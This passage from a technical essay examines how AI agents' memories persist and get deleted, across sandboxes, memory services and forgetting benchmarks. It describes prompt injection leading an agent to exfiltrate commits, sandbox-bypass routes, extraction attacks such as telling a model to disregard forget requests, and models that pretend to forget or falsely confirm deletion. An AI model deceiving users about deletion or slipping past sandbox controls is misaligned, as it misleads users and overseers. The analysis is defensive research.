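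An allowlist shrinks both W and R, because an unlisted site can neither receive a note nor return one. Its effect depends on what the listed sites accept. The default for Claude Code's cloud sessions, called Trusted, is meant for package registries and development services, yet it includes gist.github.com, a site for publishing snippets of text. It also includes every address under amazonaws.com, where Amazon's customers store files. Posting to these sites would usually require an account. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, says the dozens of entries make him nervous. He is worried about stolen data, but a site that can receive stolen data can also store a note for the next run.

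Codex's cloud version blocks internet access by default while the agent works. An operator who turns access on can limit it to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the web's request types for retrieving information, and block types such as POST and DELETE. This shrinks W and leaves R unchanged. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an attack that this limit would stop, in which hidden instructions in a bug report lead Codex to send the latest commit to an outside server with a POST request.

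A proxy can enforce the read-only limit only if it can read the request type. The read-only network mode in Codex's local version turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose way of relaying traffic, because the proxy can't inspect the encrypted contents (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Network Proxy*). Claude Code's proxy normally filters traffic by host name without decrypting it, so it can't distinguish reads from writes in encrypted requests to a permitted site. Even a GET request can carry some text in the web address, and the receiving server may store it. The limit therefore blocks the ordinary ways of writing to a website but does not reliably remove the website from W.

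Turning off an agent's network access may leave open the routes that the product needs. At Claude Code's strictest cloud setting, None, GitHub traffic still goes through a separate proxy, so an agent can push a handover note to its branch. Requests to connected outside tools travel through Anthropic's servers. The link to the Anthropic service that runs the model also stays open, and Anthropic warns that data may leave the virtual machine that way.

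If the agent saves a password in one run, a later run could use it to log in and reach records that the operator never meant to give it. Codex's cloud version supplies secrets to the setup script and removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code's cloud version gives the virtual machine only a limited credential for Git. A proxy outside the machine exchanges it for the real one and accepts pushes only to the session's current branch. The local sandbox can also give the agent a placeholder instead of a credential, and the proxy inserts the real value only in requests to approved hosts. The placeholder changes with each session, so a saved copy is useless to a later run, as is a credential that expires with the run. These measures shrink W and R, but they don't affect public sites or records that the agent has already copied.

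Runs also need to be separate from one another. OpenAI warns developers who host their own sandboxes that agents in a shared environment can access the same files and credentials. Cloudflare, which runs sandboxes as containers, deletes all files when a container stops, but the files remain available while it is active, typically for minutes to hours. One of its suggested patterns names each sandbox after a user. For the support agent, that would keep different customers' files apart, but two runs for the same customer would share files while the container stayed active. Naming each sandbox after its run would separate those too. A shared cache of downloaded software carries the same risk if runs can write to it, because one run may leave a note that the next one finds. Separate sandboxes and caches shrink R because a later run can't reach the old files, even if they still exist.

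### Defaults in Claude Code, Codex and Vibe Code Web

Documentation is good evidence of a product's design and default behavior, but it can't establish that a particular company kept the default settings or that the restrictions hold when an agent or an attacker tries to defeat them. The table lists the documented defaults.

| Product | What persists | Network | Who can change the limits | What enforces them |
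|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | All files the agent writes | No sandbox limit, because the sandbox is off | The user, unless an administrator locks the settings | Application checks and user approval; the operating system once the sandbox is on |
| Codex, local | Files in the workspace and temporary directories | Off for commands | The user, within any limits an administrator sets | The operating system, with user approval for exceptions |
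| Claude Code, cloud | Pushed branches, conversation history, the setup snapshot | Listed sites only | The user, or an administrator for shared environments | A virtual machine and a proxy |
| Codex, cloud | The changes the agent made, the setup cache | Off while the agent works | Whoever configures the environment | A container and a proxy |
| Vibe Code Web | Pushed branches, pull requests, session history | On | Mistral | A sandbox that Mistral manages |

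None of these restrictions is a prompt, but they differ considerably in strength. By default, the local version of Claude Code relies on an application check that examines the text of a command before running it, but a command can do more than its text suggests. An operating-system control restricts the running program, whatever the command looked like.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox adds that control but leaves several ways around it. File tools and hooks run outside the sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and an existing rule that allows the command also approves the retry. An administrator can use managed settings to block these retries and to prevent Claude Code from starting without the sandbox. To confine the file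 tools and hooks as well, Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process inside a container or Anthropic's separate sandbox program. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could permit retries outside the sandbox even when the user's own settings forbade them.

Codex's local sandbox is on by default, but the user can remove both the sandbox and the approval requests with a single option, nicknamed `--yolo`. OpenAI's description of how it runs Codex internally includes a configuration that permits only the read-only and workspace-write modes. This is evidence of how the limits are used as well as how they are designed, but it comes from Codex's maker and covers only that company.

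Network defaults can also differ between products from the same company. OpenAI turns the internet off while Codex's cloud agent works, but its hosted sandboxes for developers allow outbound connections unless the developer disables them. An operator who moved the support agent from Codex's cloud to a hosted sandbox could add thousands of websites to W and R without changing the agent's instructions.

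The firewall around GitHub's Copilot coding agent is on by default, but someone with access to the repository's settings can turn it off. It covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it. Neither this firewall nor Claude Code's sandbox covers MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to outside tools such as a ticket system.

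An operator can test a deployment by having one run write a harmless, distinctive phrase everywhere it can reach and having the next run search for it. This test finds leftover files and notes on permitted sites, but only where someone thought to put the phrase and look for it.

The outside tools matter most for the support agent because it reaches both the tickets and the memory service through them. Even if an operator reset its sandbox after every run, mounted the guidelines read-only and blocked the internet, a 31-day-old complaint could still be in a ticket note or the memory service.

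## Deployed systems: memory services and policy layers

A memory service can delete a complaint on day 30 regardless of what the agent does. Whether the service enforces the whole 30-day rule depends on which requests the agent is allowed to send and what data the service derives from a record before deleting it.

### One complaint in AgentCore Memory

Suppose the support agent uses AgentCore Memory, a memory service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. On day 1, a customer writes that her reading lamp arrived broken and that she needs a replacement quickly because her eyesight is failing.

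The operator's application sends her message to the service in a write request, and the service stores it as an event. According to AWS's *How it works*, an event has a timestamp and cannot change once stored. If the application sends every message automatically, the agent has no choice about what is saved at this step. If the operator has given the agent a tool for creating events, the agent decides what to save and how to word it.

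AWS checks the permissions of whoever sends a request. Each operation needs its own permission, such as the one AWS's *DeleteEvent* requires to delete an event. *Organizing Agents’ memory at scale*, an AWS article reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, explains that access to long-term records also depends on their namespace, a path that might belong to a single customer. The agent cannot influence the check, but it chooses what to do within its permissions.

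A language model inside the service then reads the event in the background and extracts facts for long-term memory. The default prompt instructs it to extract personal facts about the user, whether stated or inferred, so the lamp and the eyesight would probably both become records. In a further step, the model compares each fact with the existing records and adds a record, extends an old one or does nothing. It cannot delete records, and the prompt for this step instructs it to preserve "all specific details, timestamps, and context". An operator can rewrite these prompts, for instance to leave out health information, but the rule works only if the extracting model complies. The agent has little influence over what is extracted, since the default prompt instructs the model to take facts only from the customer's messages and use the agent's replies as context.

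According to *Memory*, a page in AWS's programming reference, the operator must set events to expire after 1 to 365 days. The page lists no such setting for long-term records. With a 30-day period, the customer's message expires after 30 days, but the two facts remain. Deleting the event by hand doesn't remove them either. PolicyLayer's *memory_delete_event*, which reproduces Amazon's description of a tool for deleting events, warns that extracted records remain.

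When the agent looks up the customer in a later run, the service searches the long-term records by meaning. It can also filter them by label, a feature AWS introduced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces metadata for long-term memory* (2026). The operator could define a label for case details and exclude old records that carry it. Either the application attaches the labels or a language model infers them from the operator's instructions. The agent chooses what to search for, but the application should add the filter to every search, because an agent that writes the filter itself can leave it out.

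Operators have to supply their own job to delete long-term records from AgentCore memory. AWS's *Delete memory records* describes a call that removes records individually. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, a repost of a tutorial by AWS staff, confirms that the service doesn't delete these records by age on its own. The tutorial provides a job that runs every night at 2:00 UTC and deletes records older than a cutoff, which is 90 days by default. The agent doesn't control the job. A record created just after 2:00 can outlast the cutoff by almost a day, so an operator with a strict 30-day deadline should set the cutoff to 29 days.

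### Limits by age and by count

OpenSearch, an open-source search engine and database, lets operators state retention more directly. OpenSearch's *Agentic memory retention* describes limits for each type of memory in a store, which it calls a memory container. A policy for the support agent might read:

```
"retention_policy": {
  "sessions":  { "retention_days": 30 },
  "long-term": { "retention_days": 30, "max_count": 2000 }
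}
```

Once a day by default, a background job deletes sessions and long-term memories older than 30 days. It also deletes the oldest long-term memories until no more than 2,000 remain. When it deletes a session, it also deletes the session's individual entries, called working memories.

The policy applies to memories stored before it was set. In OpenSearch's example, adding a limit of 100 to a container with 10,000 sessions deletes the 9,900 least recently updated. This is useful for a retention rule because the complaints already in the store may be the most overdue for deletion.

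Operators can set a deletion deadline with an age limit but not with a count limit. Under a count limit of 2,000, a complaint could stay for years in a container with little activity and disappear on day 2 in a busy one. OpenSearch also keeps history records in containers that extract long-term memories. Operators can limit these records only by count, so they can't set a 30-day deadline for them.

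OpenSearch measures age from the last update, and adding a working memory to a session counts as an update. If a customer writes every three weeks, her first complaint therefore stays in the store for as long as she keeps writing. The 30-day rule counts from when the agent first records a detail, and `retention_days` cannot be set to do that. Pinned sessions and long-term memories are exempt from both limits until somebody unpins them.

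A valid policy may also have no effect. OpenSearch calls the feature experimental, advises against using it in production and leaves it off by default. On an installation with multi-tenancy, where separate customers share one system, the job doesn't run, even for containers that have a policy.

SurrealDB, a database company, uses soft revocation, which marks a record invalid but keeps it. According to SurrealDB's *Caching and invalidation*, facts in the "context" category expire after seven days by default. An hourly sweep then gives each expired fact an end date, so ordinary reads no longer return it but queries about the past still can. An agent that can make such queries could still retrieve the complaint, and keeping the record would not satisfy a law that requires erasure. Facts in the "knowledge" and "identity" categories don't expire under this setting, so whoever or whatever assigns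 the category decides whether a complaint expires.

Amazon Bedrock Agents, another AWS product, applies the limit to the summaries it derives from past sessions. AWS's *MemoryConfiguration* (2026) allows a storage period of up to 365 days for them. A 30-day setting there covers the summaries, whereas AgentCore's event setting covers only the raw messages.

### What a correct expiry setting can miss

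The nightly workflow in the HKU SPACE AI Hub tutorial also merges records, and merging can restart the clock. After deleting expired records, the workflow scores the rest:

score = 0.4·e^(−λa) + 0.35·e^(−λb) + 0.25·min(n/50, 1)

Here a is the number of days since the record was created, b is the number of days since it was last read, and n is the number of times it has been read. The decay rate λ is −ln(0.3)/p, where p is roughly how many days an unread record should last. A language model merges records that score below 0.3, in batches of ten by default, and the workflow deletes the originals. Because the service generates creation dates itself, the merged record probably counts as new.

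The tutorial recommends p = 7 for support bots whose tickets close within days. If an unread record counts as last read on the day it was created, its score falls below 0.3 between five and six days later. The complaint may then go into one summary in the first week and another a week later. Each summary gets a new date, so a 30-day age limit might never delete the complaint. With the default p = 45, the score takes about 34 days to fall below 0.3, and the age limit deletes the complaint first. A setting meant to clear old memories sooner can therefore keep a customer's details longer. The operator could avoid this by copying the earliest source date into each summary's metadata and having the job use that date.

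The expiry setting does not cover every copy of a memory. AWS's *Memory record streaming* gives an example configuration that expires events after 30 days but also sends the full content of long-term records to Kinesis, Amazon's data-streaming service. Any program that stores the stream needs its own deletion deadline, as does the archive that the tutorial suggests for the originals of merged records in high-stakes fields. If a service keeps embeddings in an index separate from the text, the deletion job must remove the entry there too. The tutorial's five-step workflow does not cover backups.

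Delays and failed deletions leave other records in place. OpenSearch keeps returning an expired memory in search results until the deletion job removes it, and an operator can set that job to run as rarely as once a week. A date filter on every search would hide the memory in the meantime. Deleting an OpenSearch session by hand leaves its working memories behind. By default, a cleanup removes them after seven days or more, but only in containers with a retention policy. The AWS tutorial includes a program for erasure requests that lists any records it failed to delete so that staff can try again. The program deletes long-term records but leaves the raw events in place until their own expiry period ends.

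An agent can also get around a correct setting if its permissions are too broad:

| What the agent may do | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|
| Pin a memory in OpenSearch | The job skips the memory until somebody unpins it |
| Edit a long-term memory in OpenSearch | The memory's age restarts from zero |
| Change an OpenSearch container's configuration | The agent can lengthen or remove the limit |
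| Create long-term records in AgentCore Memory | The agent can copy an old complaint into a record with a new date |

An agent might pin an open complaint because the customer is waiting for an answer, and then never unpin it. The operator can reserve these permissions for maintenance programs. The AWS tutorial divides permissions among its own programs in this way. The scoring program can only list memory records, and the merging program is the only one working on those records that can create new ones.

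### MemArchitect: decay and renewal

Several research prototypes put a policy layer between the model and the store. The layer controls which records reach the model and which ones the store keeps. *MemArchitect* bases its thresholds for deleting and compressing records on this formula for retrievability:

R(t) = 1 / (1 + (19/9)·t/S)

Here t is the time since the last use of the record and S is its stability. Code computes R and raises S whenever the agent uses the record, with a larger increase if R was already low. For a record with a stability of 30 days, R falls below the deletion threshold of 0.3 after about 33 days. If the agent uses the record once after two weeks, when R is about 0.5, and the formula's difficulty parameter is 5, stability rises to about 130 days and R takes another 144 days to reach the threshold. MemArchitect detects use by comparing the words of the agent's answer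 with those of the record, so an agent could keep a complaint in the store longer just by repeating it, even without permission to change the store.

Models make some of the other decisions. A cross-encoder, a model that reads a query and a record together, discards records it scores as irrelevant. A language model presumably compresses fading records into lasting facts.

The researchers tested MemArchitect on LoCoMo-10, a set of 1,986 questions about long conversations. Using a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, the system answered 95% of the questions about time correctly, against 56% for a rival memory system called SimpleMem. Using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, it answered 27% correctly, against 72% for MemOS, which keeps all its logs. The paper attributes the poor result to the deletion of facts that came up only once, such as dates. It is unclear why the same deletion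 rules did so little harm in the comparison with SimpleMem. In each test, the same model answered the questions and graded the answers, so the scores may be less reliable.

Neither test checked whether deleted information was really gone. The paper lists only as planned work a rule that would delete summaries along with their source and a filter that would keep harmful text out of the store.

### DeLLM: deletion along recorded links

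Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, describes a system that does delete what a model derived from a record. DeLLM sits between the user and the model. For each question it searches the stored messages and gives the model up to five that are close enough in meaning. It then records in a graph which messages the model received for which reply. To delete a message m, it removes the set

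Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ whose context included m

Strict deletion propagation treats everything in the context window as a source for the model's reply. Suppose message 1 gives a customer's address and was in context when the model wrote replies 2, 4 and 8. Deleting message 1 also deletes those three replies, even if reply 8 never mentions the address.

DeLLM keeps the strict rule usable by giving the model only a few relevant messages as context. Chat systems usually include the previous exchange every time, so each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting a message would delete the rest of the conversation. Selecting messages avoids most of these chains, but it can also leave out something the model needs. On a set of conversations between people, accuracy fell from 84% to 79% with one model and from 76% to 69% with another. On a longer set of facts about invented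 authors, it rose from 68% to 89% and from 82% to 84%, probably because the models had less irrelevant text to read.

Ohrimenko then had DeLLM delete particular facts and asked the models about them. With 100 invented personas, correct answers about the deleted facts fell from 100% to 2.5%. Models with no memory scored between 1% and 2%. On the author facts, accuracy fell to 27.5% with one model and 37.5% with the other, about what they scored without memory. Accuracy on the remaining facts did not fall in any of these tests. Instructing a model with full memory to forget was much less effective.

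Deleting by similarity alone also did worse. In a test with 20 personas, a simpler system removed every message that resembled the deletion request, but it matched DeLLM only with a threshold so loose that accuracy on the remaining facts dropped to about 26%.

Once DeLLM has identified the message to delete, code can carry out the deletion. The requests in these tests specified the message. A vaguer request, such as one to forget where the user lives, requires a search by meaning, which can miss messages or select too many. An expiry job would avoid this problem because it has the identifier of every record due for deletion.

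DeLLM's graph doesn't link one user message to another. In Ohrimenko's example, a user says in one message that she lives in Paris and in another that she runs beside the Seine. Deleting the first message still leaves a strong clue to her location. Ohrimenko proposes treating summaries as derived messages and regenerating them from the remaining sources after a deletion, but leaves tool calls for later research. For the support agent, DeLLM would so far cover the conversation with the customer but not a note that the agent left in a ticket.

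### FSFM and the classifier problem

The telecommunications company China Mobile developed FSFM, which deletes records according to their estimated value. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, limit the store to 70% of full capacity. When it exceeds the limit, code deletes the lowest-scoring records. The score is

0.4 × quality + 0.3 × business value + 0.2 × recency + 0.1 × risk

Quality and business value are each worth up to 3 points. Risk is −10 for dangerous content and −2 for sensitive content, such as addresses and phone numbers. The arithmetic is exact, but some inputs are judgments about what a text contains and how useful it is. FSFM makes these judgments with pattern matching and natural-language processing, and the paper doesn't name a language model.

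Gu and colleagues tested FSFM on about 444,000 customer-service records from one Chinese province and about 434,000 from all 31, comparing it with a system that kept everything. FSFM removed all the dangerous records but kept 54% of the sensitive ones in the single province and 53% in the national sample. It kept so many partly because the penalty for sensitive content lowers a record's score by only 0.2, while high quality and business value can add 2.1. A detailed record with a customer's phone number can therefore outrank a harmless but uninformative one.

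Other results don't fit the formula. FSFM kept almost all the "general" records, low-quality content that should have been deleted early, but only about 70% of the "important" ones. Gu and colleagues call the loss of important records a trade-off, but the scores should have produced the opposite order, so either the scoring or the deletion probably worked differently from the description. The complete removal of dangerous content is also weaker evidence than it seems. Those 1,000 records came from a public collection of harmful text, so they were probably easier to distinguish from questions about phone contracts than a harmful remark in a real support conversation would be.

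Like the guards in *AgentPolicyForge*, FSFM's classifier can misread a text even though the agent cannot skip the classifier, and the rest of the layer then acts on the mistake every time. The language model that infers labels in AgentCore Memory can also make mistakes. If it labels the customer's failing eyesight as a general preference instead of a case detail, a deletion job that looks only for case details will miss it every night.

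An operator can reduce the harm by applying Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to retention periods. Every record the service extracts would expire 30 days after its earliest source, unless a person approved keeping it longer. A wrong label could then no longer extend how long a complaint is kept. But the agent would also lose harmless notes, such as the one about the courier, unless somebody took the time to approve them.

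## Experiments on agents asked to forget

A deletion timer doesn't help a customer who wants a remark deleted today. Suppose the customer with the broken lamp writes on day 12, "Please forget what I said about my eyesight." The request reaches the agent as an ordinary message, so the agent or its memory software has to recognize it as an instruction, find all the records it covers and delete them. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*

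### How BEMULA tests a request

Their benchmark, BEMULA, contains 50 conversations between an invented user and an assistant. A language model wrote them, and they range from about 100 turns to 3,500, spread over several sessions. The users make 135 requests to forget something:

| Type of request | Number | Example of what the user wants forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 32 | A medical check-up in December 2024 |
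| Several facts | 23 | A study plan and a favorite cycling trail |
| A category | 26 | All financial information |
| An inference | 13 | How long the user has lived at an address, which the user never stated |
| A period | 20 | Everything from around June 2024 |
| A replacement | 21 | An old taste in restaurants, now that the user prefers Italian ones |

The system under test takes in a conversation turn by turn and then answers questions, each in a fresh session. Some of the 1,742 questions ask directly for the information that the user wanted forgotten. Others use one of five attacks to extract it: an indirect question, a role-play, an order to disregard earlier forget requests, a yes-or-no guess at the answer, or a question that combines related facts. Three questions per conversation concern facts that no request covers. For every request except replacements, the user also states a new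 fact of the same kind, and a question checks whether the system learned it.

Each conversation has a control version, in which small talk of similar length replaces the request to forget and the assistant's reply. Without this version, a system that had never stored the eyesight remark would seem to have forgotten it on request. A system earns credit for forgetting a fact only if it gives the fact in the control version and reports it as unavailable in the version with the request.

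A language model graded the answers, and a human annotator agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled items. In the scripted conversations, the assistant always confirms the deletion, whether or not the memory system deletes the information. A deployed assistant that replied this way would often mislead its user.

### The score and the pass rate

BEMULA combines four percentages into one score:

Score = √(FE × AR) × √(PR × RLA)

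- FE, forgetting efficacy, is the share of plain questions about the target information that the system handles correctly after the request.
- AR, attack robustness, is the share of attacks that extract the information in the control version but fail after the request.
- PR, preservation, is the share of questions about unrelated facts that the system answers correctly in both versions.
- RLA, relearning accuracy, is the share of new facts that the system learns after the request.

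LangMem, a memory toolkit from LangChain, got the highest score, running on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its efficacy was 40.6%, robustness 35.7%, preservation 74.0% and relearning accuracy 89.5%. The first square root is √(0.406 × 0.357) = 0.381 and the second is √(0.740 × 0.895) = 0.814. Their product is 0.310, or 31.0 on BEMULA's scale of 100. Because the formula multiplies, a system scores zero if it either wipes its whole memory or forgets nothing.

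Xie and colleagues also report how many requests each system handled without any error. LangMem on DeepSeek handled two out of 135 (1.5%). Two other systems handled one each on the same model, and every other combination of system and model handled none.

This result is less informative than it looks. Each request comes with about 15 questions on average, and one wrong answer fails it. A system that got 95% of questions right would pass fewer than half of its requests if the errors were independent. The control condition makes the test harsher, because the published formula gives no credit for an attack that fails in both versions. A model that refuses every suspicious prompt therefore cannot pass. For the same reason, LangMem's robustness of 35.7% does not necessarily mean that the other two thirds of attacks caused a leak, which is how the paper reads it. Some of those attacks may have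 failed in both versions.

The separate percentages are more useful because an operator would need a different remedy for each kind of failure. The software may have no way to delete, the model may have picked the wrong records, or the model may have kept the fact and merely declined to repeat it.

### Systems that cannot delete

The table gives efficacy and preservation on the two stronger models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

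| System | What it can do with a forget request | Efficacy (GPT / DeepSeek) | Preservation (GPT / DeepSeek) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | Store it like any other message | 14.7% / 12.5% | 67.3% / 64.7% |
| LightMem | Nothing during the conversation, because it updates records offline | 17.9% / 12.9% | 88.0% / 94.0% |
| SimpleMem | Reflect it in the notes on the current stretch of conversation, but not change older notes | 16.1% / 17.9% | 82.7% / 84.7% |
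| A-MEM | Overwrite a related note, but not delete one | 33.0% / 29.5% | 59.3% / 54.0% |
| Mem0 | Delete similar facts, if its internal model decides to | 8.5% / 17.0% | 80.0% / 86.7% |
| LangMem | Delete notes that its search has just retrieved | 37.9% / 40.6% | 20.0% / 74.0% |
| Full Context | Leave it in the prompt as an instruction | 26.8% / 53.6% | 73.3% / 46.0% |

Naive RAG, LightMem and SimpleMem could not delete an earlier record when a user asked them to forget it. Rewording the request would not have helped, and a better model could only have kept the stored information out of its answers. The operator would have to add a delete function.

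These systems still score above zero partly because replacement requests are easier. They only require a system to give the new value, and on the two stronger models every system did so at least 61.9% of the time. The old value usually remained, and no system scored above 30.5% for robustness against attacks aimed at that value. If a customer corrects a phone number, the agent may use the new one for months while the old one stays in the store past its deadline.

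Replacements also inflate the averages. The published percentages imply that Mem0 on GPT-5.6-Luna handled 19 of the 224 efficacy questions correctly, and that at least 13 of those 19 concerned replacements. That leaves at most 6 successes among the 203 questions about information that should have been removed rather than replaced.

### Models that delete too little or too much

Mem0 could have deleted those facts, because when a new message arrives, a model inside Mem0 compares the message with similar memories and chooses whether to add, update or delete. When asked to forget something, the model seldom chose to delete, and the failed answers usually repeated the unwanted information word for word.

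LangMem's deletion feature is off by default, so Xie and colleagues turned it on. With GPT-5.6-Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as a user's street address. Over-deletion probably doesn't explain all of its preservation score of 20%, because LangMem could recall only about half of the target facts in the control version. With DeepSeek, it recalled 92% of the target facts in the control version and preserved 74% of the unrelated facts. Both tests used the same memory software, so how well it retained the right facts depended heavily on the model. With a third model, the smaller Qwen3-32B, no system scored above 9.5 overall.

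LangMem also missed records because it can delete only what its search retrieves, and a long conversation leaves more to search through. With GPT-5.6-Luna, its efficacy fell from 66.7% in the shortest fifth of conversations to 21.9% in the longest fifth. A support agent that had worked for months would have a history closer in length to the longest conversations.

Requests to forget a whole category or period were the hardest, and only LangMem and the Full Context baseline ever exceeded 30% on them. A database can easily select every record from one month if the stored date is the one the user has in mind. But a user who asks an agent to forget June 2024 means the events of that month, which may have come up in conversation a year later. The 30-day rule instead counts from the day of recording, which the memory service already has.

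In BEMULA, Xie and colleagues never issued a delete command, because they were testing whether a system would act on ordinary language. BEMULA therefore does not compare a rule the agent follows with one the environment enforces, whereas *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) does test a filter in the memory store. A support agent could do badly on BEMULA and still meet the 30-day deadline if its operator ran a nightly deletion job.

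### Withholding a fact that remains available

The Full Context baseline has no memory store and keeps the whole conversation in the model's prompt. It deletes nothing, so the model can honor a forget request only by withholding the fact. The baseline still had the highest overall score on GPT-5.6-Luna (23.1) and the highest efficacy of any system on DeepSeek (53.6%). BEMULA grades answers and does not inspect what a system has stored, so a high efficacy score is not evidence of deletion.

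Withholding is weak against an attack that tells the model to disregard any earlier request to delete or forget. Full Context earned credit on only 9.7% of these attacks with GPT-5.6-Luna and 25.2% with DeepSeek, its worst result for any attack type on both models. A later instruction can cancel an earlier one when both are text in the same prompt, but it cannot recover a fact that is no longer there.

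An agent asked to forget one fact can also withhold unrelated ones. On DeepSeek, the Full Context setup failed 81 of the 150 questions about unrelated facts, and in 66 of those it gave a blanket reply that it did not have the information. Some of the failures may not be due to the forget request, since the same setup also missed a quarter of the target facts in the control version. Still, a support agent that answered this way would withhold the order number along with the eyesight remark.

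An earlier study, *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), looked for the same effect inside the model. It trained language models to forget named information on request, then examined their layers, the successive stages of computation that lead to each word. The models still favored the real answer until the last layer, where they switched to replying that they had forgotten. The study calls this pretending to forget. Its models were older and specially trained, so the result doesn't establish how the models in BEMULA work internally.

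Within a session, a model can often only withhold information it is asked to forget, because it cannot remove text from its context window. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?*, tested how well models do this with ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 conversations in which a model had to disregard some information while still using the rest. Models did well without such interfering information but struggled when it was present. Models that remembered the conversation better were not correspondingly better at disregarding part of it, so an operator who picks a model for its recall should separately test whether it can disregard information. A more direct solution is to end the run after a forget request and start another without the old conversation.

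Some memory systems are designed to rely on withholding. When a user of *Reglos* (2026) asks it to forget something, the software applies soft revocation to the matching facts, as SurrealDB does to expired ones. It also stores the request and later shows it to the model with a rule never to rely on it. This may be enough for a customer who doesn't want the agent to bring up her eyesight again, although the request may itself reveal to the model what she wanted forgotten.

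### Deletion by command and by hand

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested what happens when software, rather than the agent, deletes memories. They planted invented codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in chat histories. Their memory system stored the messages, a list of key facts from them, or a one-sentence summary of each session. They then applied several kinds of deletion and tried to get the agent to reveal the codes.

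Removing a code from the original messages stopped the agent from revealing it from there. It did nothing to the derived records. With key-fact summaries, one model, Gemma 3 12B, still revealed 21% of the codes, the same share as with no deletion at all. GPT-4o-mini revealed 22%, against 20% without deletion. Three other methods each reduced the figure to zero:

- writing the summaries again from the cleaned messages
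- removing the code from both messages and summaries
- replacing it everywhere with a redaction marker

Most of the codes were missing from the summaries before anyone deleted anything, presumably because a random string looks unimportant. The result therefore does not show that deleting only the originals works four times out of five. A summary of a support case is supposed to keep the complaint, so more would probably survive there.

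The zeros should also be interpreted with caution. The forget test used 50 chat histories, and Chen and colleagues counted only exact copies of a code and did not check embeddings or caches for traces. A string search can find XQ7-VIOLET-3829, but a search for the customer's words "my eyesight is failing" would miss the paraphrase "has trouble seeing". Rewriting the summary from the cleaned conversation avoids this problem for derived records, as long as a person or program has found every original passage.

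Users of commercial assistants usually delete memories by hand, a method BEMULA excludes. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested manual deletion on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each and mentioned these attributes in ordinary conversations. They then deleted the chat history and stored memories, waited 48 hours and asked about the attributes again. Averaged over their tests, Claude still disclosed the right answer in 2.1% of responses, Gemini in 3.7%, Copilot in 10.4%, Replika in 15.4% and ChatGPT in 17.8%.

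Here the user gave an explicit command and the company's software was responsible for carrying it out, so no agent had to interpret anything. The results suggest that deletion enforced by infrastructure can also be incomplete, though they don't show where the information survived. In accounts that had held only ordinary conversations, Copilot answered 24.8% of direct questions correctly with its stored memories in place and 23.8% after they were deleted. In accounts where the researchers had also pasted in text containing phrases like "remember this", the figure fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. Deletion may have taken longer than 48 hours in some accounts, which could explain the difference. A few correct answers may also have been guesses, because an attribute such as relationship status has few possible values, although the researchers chose unusual values where they could.

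Another problem with deleting items one by one is that the user has to find them. In the accounts with ordinary conversations, specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the assistants' visible memory lists did.

### Instructions given in advance

A customer could also say at the start, "Don't keep anything about my health." Under this standing instruction, the agent has to avoid saving health information, whereas a later request would require it to find and delete what it had saved. This should be easier at first, since no summaries exist yet. But the agent has to recognize that the instruction covers every later remark about health, perhaps weeks after the customer gave it.

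BEMULA can't measure whether an agent obeys a continuing instruction not to store a kind of information. One of its users says, "Don't store any of my financial information," and asks the assistant to delete what it already has. But the relearning question that accompanies such a request rewards the system for storing a new fact of the same kind, so an agent that followed her instruction would lose points.

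*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) includes a test called selective forgetting, in which agents are instructed in advance to prefer the newest of several conflicting facts. An agent can follow this instruction while keeping all the old facts. The invented user profiles in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) come closer to a retention rule because they list categories that the user does not want stored, but such a list is only a starting point for testing whether an agent obeys.

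Indirect evidence comes from habits that companies say they have trained into their products. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reproduces a help page from January 2026 in which OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user explicitly asks. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues that summer, the invented users mentioned such details without asking ChatGPT to remember them, but it retained 91% of the health attributes and all of the sensitive life events. The model may not have behaved as trained, or a different part of the product may have kept the information. ChatGPT's visible memory list contained only about half of what the audit found, so training that affects only that list would not cover everything the product retains.

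Claude was more cautious in the same audit, storing none of the identifiers, such as phone numbers, email addresses and legal names, after ordinary conversations. But when the researchers pasted in documents containing phrases like "remember this" and asked for a summary or rewrite, Claude stored half of the identifiers. A support agent that reads forwarded emails could do the same if a customer had written "please remember my new number" to a colleague. The gate that Xu and colleagues built would be one way to check the write separately.

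Researchers could test a prohibition directly with BEMULA's paired design, running the same conversations with and without the instruction. They would then check whether the store contains forbidden facts and whether harmless ones are missing. They would need to repeat the check after long gaps and after pasted text that prompts the agent to remember something. BEMULA covers only conversational memory, and its creators note that an agent with tools can leave a forgotten value in a cache, a log or an outside service. For the support agent, the inspection would have to include its working files and ticket notes.

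## Experiments that compare an instruction with a filter

In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung tested an instruction and a filter on the same task, in which an agent had to avoid acting on a company policy that a newer one had replaced. The task concerns the use of an old record rather than its deletion because many memory systems practice soft revocation, which leaves revoked records in memory.

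The researchers tested five systems. Mem0 and LangMem also appeared in BEMULA. Graphiti stores facts as links in a graph and labels each link with the dates between which the fact was true. Zep uses the same engine as Graphiti. Cognee builds a searchable graph from documents.

### One policy, from the store to the action

One of the nine scenarios concerns approval for a deploy, the release of new software. An old policy lets a single reviewer approve a deploy, and its replacement forbids this. The test runs as follows:

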